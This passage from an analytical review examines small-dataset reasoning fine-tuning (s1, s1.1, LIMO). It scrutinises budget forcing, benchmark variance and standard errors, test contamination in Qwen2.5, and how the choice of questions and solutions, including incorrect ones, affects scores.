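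s1 led o1-preview by 7.5 points on MATH500, or 9% in relative terms. Its lead on AIME 2024 shrinks to 5.4 points without budget forcing, and the full o1 scored far above both models there, with 74.4%. s1 was competitive with o1-preview in mathematics but not in science, where o1-preview was well ahead with 73.3% on GPQA Diamond.

### The same questions with a different teacher

Muennighoff and colleagues released s1.1 a week after s1. They kept the 1,000 questions and the training procedure but replaced Gemini's traces with ones from R1. An appendix to their paper gives the results, again without budget forcing.

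| Test | s1, Gemini traces (%) | s1.1, R1 traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| MATH500 | 92.6 | 94.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.6 | 60.6 |

The improvement on AIME 2024 is only two problems, which could easily be luck, but it is seven on AIME 2025, a contest held after s1 came out. The new traces are the likely cause, since the questions and training procedure were the same. R1 is the stronger teacher (it scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against Gemini's 60.0%), and Claude graded 63.0% of its solutions as correct. The researchers also tried traces from Claude 3.7, which gave worse results than R1's, but they don't report the scores.

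The appendix also complicates the comparison with large datasets. DeepSeek had fine-tuned its own 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 examples, 800 times as many as s1.1 used. In the main comparison, Muennighoff and colleagues list this model at 72.6% on AIME 2024, far ahead of s1. In the appendix, they list it at 58.3% on the same test and 49.6% on AIME 2025. They don't explain the discrepancy. If the appendix is right, s1.1 is about level with DeepSeek's model, but if the main comparison is right, it is 16 points behind on AIME 2024.

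### LIMO's 817 problems

Ye and colleagues started with a much larger pool of tens of millions of problems and kept only those in mathematics. Their sources included past AIME papers, the MATH dataset and NuminaMath, a large collection ranging from high school exercises to advanced competition problems.

LIMO's first filter used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and dropped every problem the model could solve within a few attempts. The researchers then sampled several attempts at each remaining problem from much stronger models, including R1 and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model. They kept a problem only if even these models had a low success rate, though they don't say how low. Finally, they balanced the set across areas of mathematics and levels of difficulty and removed problems that tested the same ideas, which left 817 problems.

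Like the s1 filter, LIMO's removes problems that are easy for the student model, but it also removes those that are easy for the best available teacher models, which makes good solutions harder to find. Ye and colleagues collected official solutions where they existed and added others, including traces generated by stronger reasoning models. They then selected from these solutions for quality.

This selection can make the training data better than the teacher's typical output. Suppose R1 solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and the researchers keep only that one. The student then trains on reasoning that R1 itself seldom produces. The small set of examples is therefore selected from a much larger number of attempts.

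In the first version of the paper (February 2025), LIMO scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH500. Ye and colleagues measured the starting model at 16.5% and 79.4%, lower than the s1 team had found. They later reported that the 817-example model scored 44.6% on AIME 2025, a little below s1.1.

### A 40.5-point improvement on what?

The first edition of LIMO reports in its abstract a "40.5% absolute improvement across 10 diverse benchmarks". The number is correct, but it is LIMO's lead over a model that Ye and colleagues had made worse by fine-tuning it on 100,000 NuminaMath examples, not LIMO's improvement over the starting model.

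| Compared with | Average score (%) | Lead of LIMO, February 2025 (72.8%) | Lead of LIMO, July 2025 (78.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on NuminaMath-100k | 32.3 | 40.5 points | 45.8 points |
| Starting model | 49.9 | 22.9 points | 28.2 points |
| Model trained on OpenThoughts-114k | 58.3 | 14.5 points | 19.8 points |

Fine-tuning on 817 examples raised the model's score 22.9 points above the starting model's in the first edition. OpenThoughts-114k is the better test of whether a small, careful dataset can beat a large one, because its roughly 114,000 reasoning examples did improve the model. The 817 examples still led by 14.5 points, which is impressive against a dataset 140 times the size. The NuminaMath comparison mostly shows that fine-tuning on unsuitable solutions can do harm.

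The abstract's comparison of LIMO with "previous strong SFT-based models" has the same problem. It gives their scores as 6.5% on AIME and 59.2% on MATH. On the model's download page, Ye and colleagues label these scores "Previous SOTA" (state of the art) and give the size of the training set as more than 100,000 examples. But LIMO's starting model already scored higher on both tests, with 16.5% and 79.4%.

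The 6.5% figure was also not the best that SFT had achieved by then. The s1 paper lists two models from January 2025 that were each fine-tuned on 17,000 reasoning examples. Sky-T1 scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, and Bespoke-32B scored 63.3%. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, which Ye and colleagues used to filter their own problems, was also trained with SFT alone. LIMO's result was very good for 817 examples, but it was not an improvement from 6.5%.

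### The revised edition

The LIMO figures also depend on the version of the paper. The Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) accepted the paper on 8 July 2025, and three weeks later Ye and colleagues released an update with a new dataset and a new model, which they call LIMO-v2.

Ye and colleagues chose the 800 examples in the new set from a pool of 2,125 questions by ranking each question's best solution with a rule-based quality score. The model trained on them reached 63.3% on AIME 2024 and 95.6% on MATH500, and LIMO's average over all the benchmarks rose from 72.8% to 78.1%. The scores for the comparison models did not change, so the 5.3-point rise comes from the new version of LIMO alone. The rise is another sign that the choice of examples matters when there are so few.

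The table below sets the recipes side by side. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the two teams measured them differently.

| | s1 | LIMO, February 2025 | LIMO, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Subjects | Mostly mathematics, some science | Mathematics | Mathematics |
| Solutions | Gemini, wrong ones included | Official solutions and reasoning models | Best-scoring solution for each question |
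| Examples | 1,000 | 817 | 800 |
| AIME 2024 (%) | 50.0 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| MATH500 (%) | 92.6 | 94.8 | 95.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 56.6 | 66.7 | 70.7 |

### The LIMO hypothesis

Ye and colleagues propose a general explanation, which they call the Less-Is-More Reasoning hypothesis, or LIMO hypothesis. It holds that once pretraining has given a model comprehensive knowledge of a field, "sophisticated reasoning capabilities can emerge through minimal but precisely orchestrated demonstrations". It has two conditions:

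1. The model's parameters already contain the knowledge that the task requires.
2. The demonstrations break hard problems into detailed, logical steps, so that they show the model how to use what it knows.

The LIMO hypothesis extends LIMA's idea from the style of answers to the reasoning that produces them. Ye and colleagues argue that this became possible only when models had seen far more mathematics in pretraining and could write long chains of thought, neither of which LIMA's tasks required.

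LIMO also claims that more complex tasks do not inherently require more examples. It concludes that *any* sophisticated form of reasoning might be activated with very few examples, and calls this a promising route to artificial general intelligence. These are broad conclusions to draw from one main starting model and mostly mathematical benchmarks.

A more basic difficulty is that the hypothesis is hard to refute. If 800 examples fail to produce some ability, its defenders can reply that the model lacked the knowledge or that the demonstrations weren't good enough. To rule out these replies, someone would have to measure the model's knowledge and the quality of the demonstrations beforehand. Ye and colleagues test whether prior knowledge matters by fine-tuning an older Qwen model on the same examples, with much worse results, but they leave how much knowledge is enough to future work.

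Muennighoff and colleagues offer a similar but more modest explanation. They hypothesize that the model's pretraining data already contained large amounts of reasoning, and that their fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. They compare this to LIMA's hypothesis.

Yang, one of the s1 paper's four joint lead authors, seems to have kept to this view. In the doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) introduces a chapter on improving pretraining with a section on sample-efficient reasoning, and discusses pretraining as the foundation of capability. Yang also notes that fine-tuning is a very inefficient way to give a model new knowledge from a small body of text. If so, 1,000 traces are unlikely to have taught s1 much new mathematics, though they could have taught it a new way of working.

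### What was unlocked?

The claim that a little fine-tuning "unlocked" an ability the model already had is less straightforward for s1 and LIMO than for LIMA, for two reasons.

s1 and LIMO both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, whereas LIMA started from a base model. Both reasoning papers sometimes call Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct their "base model", which is misleading. Its score of around 80% on MATH500 shows that it could already work through competition problems step by step. Fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples turned it from a model that reasoned briefly into one that reasons at length, but these results don't show that 1,000 examples would do the same for a model fresh from pretraining.

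The other complication is that both projects used reasoning traces from stronger models. Ye and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a compute-intensive search for good lines of reasoning, and say their own method constructs such reasoning directly. But R1, one of the models that supplied part of LIMO's training data, learned to reason through this kind of search. Gemini generated all of s1's traces. Training s1 and LIMO took little compute partly because Google and DeepSeek had already trained the models they learned from. A developer with no stronger model to copy would have had a harder time.

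There is good evidence that the model already had some of these abilities before fine-tuning. LIMO's training data was all mathematics, yet its first version scored 66.7% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with the 49.0% that the s1 team measured for the starting model. The two groups' methods differ, so the true gain may be smaller than 17.7 points. But the model can't have learned much organic chemistry from 817 mathematics problems, so it must have been making better use of chemistry it had learned before fine-tuning.

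The wrong answers in s1's data suggest the same thing. Nearly half of the solutions were incorrect, yet the model solved nearly twice as many AIME problems after training as before, so it can't have improved by memorising correct results. But a trace with a wrong final answer may still contain many sound steps, so this doesn't prove that the model learned only the outward form of reasoning.

The s1.1 results are harder to explain by unlocking alone. If the examples only trained the model to think for longer, traces from any competent teacher should work about as well, but R1's traces gave much better results on AIME 2025 than Gemini's. R1's traces may have demonstrated more clearly something the model could already do, or they may have taught it new ways of checking and exploring. The higher score is consistent with both explanations.

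The model probably had most of the facts and techniques already, but copied at least part of its habit of working at length (trying an approach, doubting it, going back) from the teacher. This counts as unlocking if a latent ability is anything that a small amount of training brings out. A stricter definition would require that the model could have produced such reasoning without a stronger model's text to imitate, and these experiments can't settle whether it could.

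Muennighoff and colleagues tested the starting model without fine-tuning, sampling 64 attempts per question and taking the most common answer. It still scored lower than s1. This doesn't show that the starting model lacked the ability, because a majority vote counts only the most common answer. A model that gave the right answer in five of the 64 attempts and the same wrong answer in ten would be marked wrong.

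## What the reasoning scores depend on: thinking length, small tests and contamination

The same s1 model scores 50.0%, 53.3% or 56.7% on AIME 2024, depending on how a program intervenes in its reasoning. Changing the prompt, the computer or another part of the test procedure can change a score by as much or more. Some of the test problems may also have been in the model's pretraining data.

### Budget forcing

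The interference is budget forcing. It acts on the marker that s1 writes between its reasoning and its answer:

1. Let the model write its reasoning, one token at a time.
2. If the reasoning reaches a maximum length, insert the end marker and, optionally, the words "Final Answer:". The model then has to answer with what it has.
3. If the model tries to write the end marker itself and the program has extensions left, block the marker, add the word "Wait" and return to step 1.
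4. Otherwise, let the model finish.

None of this changes the model's parameters. In one example, s1 counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies budget forcing as single-trajectory scaling, because all the extra computation goes into one line of reasoning. This is easy to organise, but if the model misinterprets the problem early on, it can recover only by correcting itself. Other methods sample several complete answers and choose among them, or search over partial solutions.

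### Control, scaling and performance

Muennighoff and colleagues use three measures to compare ways of controlling thinking length. They run each method several times on one test, with a different limit each time. The $m$ runs are numbered from the fewest thinking tokens to the most, and run $i$ uses $t_i$ tokens and scores $s_i$.

Control is the share of runs that stay between a lower limit $\ell_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ (the researchers usually set only the upper one):

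$$\text{Control} = \frac{\text{number of runs with } \ell_i \le t_i \le u_i}{m}$$

Scaling is the average slope between all pairs of runs, or how much accuracy rises with each extra token:

$$\text{Scaling} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{s_j - s_i}{t_j - t_i}$$

Performance is the best accuracy in any run:

$$\text{Performance} = \max_i s_i$$

The results on AIME 2024 were as follows. The unit of scaling is presumably percentage points per thousand tokens.

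| Method | Control (%) | Scaling | Performance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100 | 15 | 56.7 |
| Token limit in the prompt | 40 | −24 | 40.0 |
| Token limit in the prompt, with budget forcing | 100 | 13 | 40.0 |
| Step limit in the prompt | 60 | 3 | 36.7 |
| Step limit in the prompt, with budget forcing | 100 | 6 | 36.7 |
| Prompt to think briefly or at length | 50 | 25 | 36.7 |
| Resampling until the reasoning is short enough | 100 | −35 | 40.0 |

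The model couldn't count its own tokens, and when the prompt allowed fewer steps, it made each step longer. Asking for short or long thinking gave the steepest slope of accuracy against thinking length, but that slope is based on only two runs.

The negative slope for resampling means that accuracy fell as the length limit rose. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that s1 writes short reasoning when it is on the right track from the start, and long reasoning when it makes mistakes and has to backtrack. Long responses can therefore be wrong more often, even if cutting them short would lower their accuracy further.

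A weakness of the scaling measure is that a method can get a steep slope by scoring badly when the token limit is tight. Suppose three runs use 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens and score 30%, 40% and 50%. The slope, averaged over each pair of runs, is 3.6 points per thousand tokens. If the shortest run had scored 10% instead, the average would be 8.1, although no run had improved.

### How much does "Wait" add?

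The s1 model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 when allowed to stop by itself, 53.3% when "Wait" was added twice, and 56.7% when it was added four times. The score had levelled off by six additions, and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into a loop. The choice of word made little difference. With two extensions, "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no word at all each gave 50.0%, one problem fewer than "Wait".

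No single setting listed in the s1 paper's appendix produced all three published scores of 56.7% on AIME, 93.0% on MATH500 and 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. Adding "Wait" four times gave the best AIME score but only 92.2% on MATH500 and 58.6% on GPQA Diamond. Adding it twice gave higher scores on those two tests.

Adding "Wait" four times raised s1's score on AIME 2025 from 26.7% to 36.7%, a gain of three problems. For s1.1, the version trained on R1's traces, adding it once or twice did not change the score on either AIME test, but it raised the GPQA Diamond score from 60.6% to as much as 63.6%, a gain of about six questions.

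In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) argues that s1's rising accuracy curve comes mostly from cutting its reasoning short. Wu tested s1 and four other models on AIME 2024. For s1 and three of the others, accuracy fell each time Wu lowered the maximum length. The fourth, DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, did not stop when instructed. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model for s1, produced the same kind of curve with limits of 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, without any training on long reasoning. Some problems need more reasoning than others, so a tighter limit leads to more premature answers.

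Figures in the s1 paper fit this account. The rightmost point on its AIME 2024 curve is at an average of 7,320 thinking tokens, while a model trained in the same way averaged 6,984 with no control over its thinking length. If the two averages are comparable, lengthening the model's thinking covers only about 5% of the horizontal axis.

Wu also tracked individual answers as more "Wait"s were added. After one "Wait", s1 solved one problem but missed another, and after two it missed the first and solved the second. The score rose after the fourth "Wait" and fell again after the fifth. Most answers never changed. With some randomness in sampling, DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 86.7% of the time after a second "Wait", sometimes after writing that it would re-check. Without a way to check whether an answer is right, nobody can tell when to stop adding "Wait".

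Wu concludes that s1 only resembles models such as R1, which learn through reinforcement learning to think for longer and reach scores they could not reach before. This is a fair criticism of the curve, but fine-tuning did raise the limit that the curve approaches. The starting model seldom writes more than about a thousand tokens and solves few AIME problems however long it is allowed to continue, while s1 uses several thousand tokens and solves about half. Wu's results do not affect the 50.0% that s1 scored without budget forcing.

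Muennighoff and colleagues also claim that thinking longer beats sampling more answers, because a majority vote over 64 answers from the starting model didn't catch up with s1. But this compares a fine-tuned model with an untuned one, so fine-tuning could explain the difference. When they ran parallel methods on s1 itself, a tree search guided by a separate scoring model did better than longer thinking. (They controlled length there by prompting for up to 512 steps, and 12 of the 30 responses overran the model's maximum length.)

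### Two problems out of 30

If a model solves a proportion $p$ of problems of a certain kind, the standard error of its score on $n$ of them is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $n = 30$, the standard error is 0.091, or about 9 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 50% gives a range from about 32% to 68%. The rise from 50.0% to 56.7% is a difference of only two problems. If two answers changed and each was equally likely to get better or worse, both would improve one time in four. For two independent scores near 50%, a test needs about 450 problems before a gap of 6.7 points reaches two standard errors of the difference.

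The error ranges that Muennighoff and colleagues give for some of their comparisons are just as wide. For two models that scored 50.0% and 53.3%, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −13.3 to +20.0 percentage points.

Averaging over many attempts, as Ye and colleagues do for LIMO, removes only part of the error. Say the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ and makes $K$ attempts at each problem. Then

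$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{1}{K}\,\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}\right]$$

where the bar means the average over problems. The first term reflects the choice of problems, since a different 30 might have suited the model better. The other is luck within each attempt, and only this shrinks as $K$ grows. A model that always solves the same 15 problems will score 50% on every rerun, but the standard error is still 9 points. Testing two models on the same problems helps, because a hard set usually lowers both scores.

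### One model, three scores

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that both s1 and LIMO fine-tuned, has at least three published scores on AIME 2024. Temperature in this table sets how randomly a model picks its tokens; at zero, it always picks the most probable one.

| Measured by | Score (%) | Temperature | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 26.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Ye and colleagues | 16.5 | 0.7 | 16 |
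| Wu | 13.3 | 0.7 | 3 |

Chance could account for much of the gap. If a model solves 16.5% of such problems on average, its score on a single run has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so getting eight answers right instead of five would not be very surprising. Temperature may also matter, because occasionally sampling an unlikely token can introduce an error that ruins a calculation.

But the two teams' MATH500 scores also differ, at 84.0% in the s1 paper and 79.4% in the LIMO paper. Both teams took a single answer per problem at temperature 0 on this test, so random sampling can't explain the 23-problem difference. The most likely causes are the prompt and the way each team extracted and graded the answers. For instance, Wu told the model to solve each problem "efficiently and clearly", which might well encourage it to write less.

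Grading rules can also favour one model. Ye and colleagues noticed that LIMO sometimes repeated itself at the end of a long output, and in those cases they took the most likely final answer from the response. This is a reasonable way to measure whether the model found the solution, but stricter grading would have lowered LIMO's score.

Published settings aren't always enough to resolve this. A later review lists LIMO as tested once at temperature 0, which doesn't match the LIMO paper's account of its AIME runs. Hariri and colleagues argue that a score reflects the whole system that produced it, including the prompt, sampling settings, stopping rule and grader, and that researchers should report all of these.

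The apparent gain depends heavily on which starting score is used. s1 improved by 23.3 points and LIMO by 40.6, about 17 points more. Ten of those 17 points arise because the two teams measured different scores for the same starting model.

### Reruns on other seeds and machines

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), the review that lists those settings, also measured how much scores vary when the model stays the same. It ran each of nine reasoning models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times with different random seeds, the numbers that start off the random sampling. Scores on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, varied by up to 15 points. The paper calls this a standard deviation, but it is more likely a range, because 30 independently solved problems can't give a standard deviation above about 9 points.

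Other changes also mattered:

- Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved average scores by up to 15 points.
- Changing top-p, which restricts sampling to the more probable tokens, moved them by up to 8.
- Running the same model on five computer clusters gave AIME 2024 scores up to 8 points apart for one model and 6 for another.
- Switching between two evaluation programs moved the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 from 22.2% to 17.7%.
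- Leaving out the chat template (the labels that mark who is speaking) lowered scores, particularly for instruction-tuned models.

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee a repeatable result either. Muennighoff and colleagues report that the number of problems processed together, or how the software divides the model among chips, can change the arithmetic very slightly. They saw pairs of outputs that matched for thousands of tokens, then differed in one token and ended with different answers. Such a difference can grow more when the reasoning is long, because more tokens follow it.

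Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. They retested many published models this way, with settings tuned for each, and found that several reported gains from reinforcement learning disappeared. SFT on reasoning traces held up better. Their results for the small s1.1 model, with the standard deviation over runs after each AIME score, were:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (%) | s1.1, 7 billion parameters (%) |
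|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 19.0 ± 3.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.3 ± 3.4 | 21.0 ± 5.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.8 | 59.5 |
| MATH500 | 77.1 | 80.8 |
| Minerva | 34.9 | 37.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7 | 48.2 |

With ten runs, the standard error from sampling is only about 1.4 points for the gap on AIME 2024 and 2 points for the gap on AIME 2025, so sampling luck can't explain either gain. The choice of problems is also unlikely to have favoured the same model on all six tests by chance. This is probably the best independent check of a 1,000-example reasoning dataset here, though it covers a much smaller model than the one that made s1 known.

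The fine-tuned model also keeps its lead when both models get more attempts. On AIME 2024, the lead grew from 5.7 points with one attempt per problem to 13.5 points with ten. If fine-tuning had only made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve, the lead should have shrunk.

### Did Qwen2.5 see the tests?

A test is contaminated if its problems appeared in the model's training data. Muennighoff and colleagues removed fine-tuning questions that shared long strings of words with their tests, but the test problems could still have been in the starting model's pretraining data.

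Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by showing models the first part of a problem and letting them continue. One prompt stopped at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then solved it. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, invented a different question. The table gives the share of problems each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60% of the text.

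| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete MATH500 problems, compared with 2.0% for LiveMathBench. This is hard to explain without memorisation, since skill at mathematics alone isn't enough to work out how an unfinished question ends. The effect disappears on the two newer tests, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models.

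Wu and colleagues did not test the 32-billion-parameter model that s1 and LIMO fine-tuned. Its pretraining was probably similar to that of Qwen2.5-7B, so it may well have memorised at least as much.

Contamination inflates a model's score, but not necessarily its gain from fine-tuning, because the model had memorised the same material before and after. However, fine-tuning could make that material easier to recall. Wu and colleagues show that something similar can happen in reinforcement learning. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, its MATH500 score rose noticeably, while a Llama model gained little or got worse. They then tested models on randomly generated arithmetic, which no model could have memorised, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

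They attribute the gain from random rewards to recalled answers. But long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in many ways, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate memorisation. Much of the gain also came from the model adapting to the chat template. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already learned the template, gained much less. s1 and LIMO also started from an instruction-tuned model.

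s1 itself scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 and only 26.7% on AIME 2025, which looks suspicious. But s1.1 has the same starting model, and so the same memories, and fell only from 56.7% to 50.0%. Other models listed in the s1 paper also did worse on the 2025 contest, including o3-mini on its low setting, which fell from 56.3% to 42.1%. The later contest was probably harder for language models, and with 30 problems in each year some of s1's larger drop may be chance.

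### Which gains survive

The standard errors below are calculated from the published scores as if the two models had answered different problems. This probably makes them somewhat too large, especially for LIMO on AIME, where Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts.

| Comparison | Test | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 with and without budget forcing | AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
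| s1 with budget forcing and o1-preview | AIME 2024 | 12.1 | 12.8 |
| s1 and its starting model | AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 12.2 |
| s1 and its starting model | GPQA Diamond | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| s1 and its starting model | MATH500 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| LIMO and its starting model | AIME 2024 | 40.6 | 11.3 |
| LIMO and its starting model | GPQA Diamond | 18.7 | 4.9 |
| LIMO and its starting model | MATH500 | 15.4 | 2.1 |

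The gain from budget forcing and the lead over o1-preview are both too small to rely on. s1's own gain on AIME 2024 is borderline. Its gain on MATH500 is far outside sampling error, but MATH500 also shows the strongest signs of contamination.

LIMO's gains are too large for sampling error to plausibly explain, and they also appear on less familiar tests. Ye and colleagues built several of these tests from recent Chinese examinations to reduce contamination, and LIMO's training data contained no problems in Chinese. The score rose from 27.3% to 75.4% on problems from the 2024 national high school league, and from 48.2% to 73.4% on graduate school entrance examinations. Some of these examinations may still be old enough to be in Qwen2.5's pretraining data, but memorisation is unlikely to explain gains of this size, because the starting model had the same pretraining and scored much lower.

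AIME 2025 carries less risk of contamination because it took place after the starting model's release. s1.1 scored 50.0% on it without budget forcing. The s1 paper gives no AIME 2025 score for the starting model, but if that model matched the highest of its three AIME 2024 scores, 26.7%, it would solve seven fewer problems than s1.1.

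## Which questions and solutions make a small dataset work

Muennighoff and colleagues kept about one question in 59 for s1, Ye and colleagues kept 817 out of tens of millions for LIMO, and both teams credit much of their results to this careful filtering. Each example pairs a question with a worked solution. Experiments that change only one of the two suggest that the solution matters more, and that it can be useful even when its answer is wrong.

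### Testing s1's selection rules

Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same starting model on three other sets of 1,000 examples from their pool. They drew one set at random, spread another evenly across fields without regard to difficulty, and filled the third with the longest reasoning traces. They also trained a model on all 59,000 examples, which took 394 chip-hours, compared with seven for 1,000 examples.

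On AIME 2024, the model trained on s1K (the 1,000 examples used to train s1) scored 50.0%. The model trained on the random set scored 36.7%, the one trained on the diverse set 26.7%, and the one trained on the full pool 53.3%. The table shows 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points, for each model's score minus the s1K model's score.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
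| 1,000 random | about −27 to −3 | −4.8 to 0.0 | −12.6 to 2.5 |
| 1,000 most diverse | −40.0 to −10.0 | −4.0 to 0.2 | −10.1 to 5.1 |
| 1,000 longest | −36.7 to 0.0 | −5.0 to −0.2 | −5.1 to 10.1 |
| All 59,000 | −13.3 to 20.0 | −2.6 to 2.2 | −6.6 to 8.6 |

There was no clear difference on GPQA Diamond, where the model trained on the longest traces scored two points higher than the one trained on s1K. On MATH500, training on the longest traces was probably slightly worse than training on s1K (90.4% against 93.0%). Training on the full pool gave about the same scores as s1K on all three tests.

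On AIME, only the gap between s1K and the diverse set is convincing. The random set's whole interval is below zero, but its model solved only four fewer problems than s1K's. In the best case for s1K, its model solved everything the random set's model solved plus four more. If each of those four differences could equally well have gone either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. The diverse set's model solved seven fewer problems, and seven such differences would all go the same way one time in 64. Another random draw of 1,000 examples might also have produced a better or worse model, and the s1 paper lists just one.

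The comparison doesn't isolate the effects of difficulty and diversity either. More than a third of s1K came directly from past AIME questions and from the GPQA and MATH datasets, so some of its lead may come from its resemblance to the tests.

### Hard questions and long solutions

Ye and colleagues compared three sets of 500 problems. Simple-500 came from the two easiest levels of the MATH dataset, Complex-500 from its three hardest levels, and Advanced-500 from past AIME papers. R1 wrote all the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each set.

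The model trained on Advanced-500 scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, and Ye and colleagues estimate that choosing harder problems added 16 points. It also scored highest on MATH500, at 91.2%, even though the other two training sets came from the MATH dataset and Advanced-500 did not. Its advantage therefore can't come entirely from training on problems that resemble the test.

But the model trained on Advanced-500 probably saw longer reasoning as well as harder questions, because when Ye and colleagues tried various models on the sets, correct solutions got longer as the problems got harder. The easy problems also helped a good deal. If the 16 points are the difference from Simple-500, the model trained on that set scored about 35% on AIME 2024, roughly twice the 16.5% the same team measured for the starting model.

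In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) varied the difficulty of the problems while keeping the solutions similar in length. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on 50 solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, then tested it on 256 problems from AIME and another American contest, with 64 attempts at each.

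Du and colleagues called a problem easy if QwQ solved it in at least 70% of attempts, and hard if it solved it in at most 30%. Average accuracy per attempt on the test was 19.4% after training on hard problems, 21.0% on medium ones and 21.2% on easy ones. The order reversed when they took the most common of 64 answers, with 35.9% for hard, 34.4% for medium and 31.6% for easy. Majority-vote scores on this test have a standard error of about 3 points, so neither pattern is good evidence that difficulty matters. Even the easy problems were at competition level, so the result doesn't rule out a difference between training on AIME problems and training on the simplest ones in MATH.

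Even questions that a model can already solve seem to make useful training data. The filters behind s1 and LIMO removed such questions, but Yu, Liang and colleagues (*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, 2026) trained models only on them. They kept problems that the starting model had solved in at least seven of eight attempts, which left 444 for one model and 643 for another. They then sampled many solutions to each problem. The models improved almost as much as they did when trained on 3,000 random problems.

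The number of different problems also seems to matter little if there are enough solutions. Du and colleagues measured 21.2% accuracy per attempt after training on ten problems with five solutions each, and 19.3% after training on 50 problems with one each. Yu and colleagues sampled 128 solutions to each of 500 problems, then four to each of 16,000, and kept the correct ones; average scores barely changed. In LIMA, by contrast, more varied prompts appeared to help, possibly because a letter and a recipe need different formats, while the same working habits suit most mathematics problems.

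### Better solutions, and wrong ones

To test the effect of solution quality, Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 LIMO problems into five levels. The best solutions were well organised, with every step explained and the work thoroughly checked. Those in the middle sometimes skipped crucial steps, and the worst listed the basic steps with little explanation or checking. Models trained on the best solutions beat those trained on the worst by about 15 points on AIME 2024 and 12 on MATH500, and scores fell with each drop in quality.

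The MATH500 gap is about 60 questions, far too large to be sampling error. But the levels combine several qualities, so the experiment doesn't show which one helped. Models trained on better solutions also wrote longer responses, with more words such as "wait" and "maybe". The levels may partly reflect whether a person or a model wrote each solution.

Quality in this sense is different from correctness. Graders judged only 53.6% of s1K's solutions correct, yet a model trained on them still improved greatly. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) claim that the structure of a long chain of thought is critical, while the content of individual steps has minimal effect. They report that performance changed little when they trained models on incorrect solutions or on solutions without reasoning keywords.

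Yu and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether the solutions need to be correct. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, which gave 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 incorrect ones. They then fine-tuned several models on each set separately. On mathematics tests, models trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and their gain over the starting model was 94.7% as large. Average scores on science, programming and general reasoning usually differed by about a point between the two groups.

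Models trained on incorrect solutions didn't simply copy the errors. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of the training problems before fine-tuning, 34.6% after training on incorrect solutions to them, and 36.4% after training on correct ones.

This is good evidence that correct final answers matter little, but the two sets weren't perfectly matched. Harder problems produce more failures, so the incorrect set must lean towards them, and it was also 16% larger. Either difference could have offset some of the harm from the errors. The solutions averaged 1,337 tokens, much shorter than the traces in s1 or LIMO, but Du and colleagues found the same thing with longer traces. Training on 50 incorrect ones gave 21.2% accuracy per attempt, compared with 19.3% for 50 correct ones.

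As with s1's wrong answers, most steps in an incorrect solution may still be sound. None of these studies trained a model on reasoning that was nonsense throughout.

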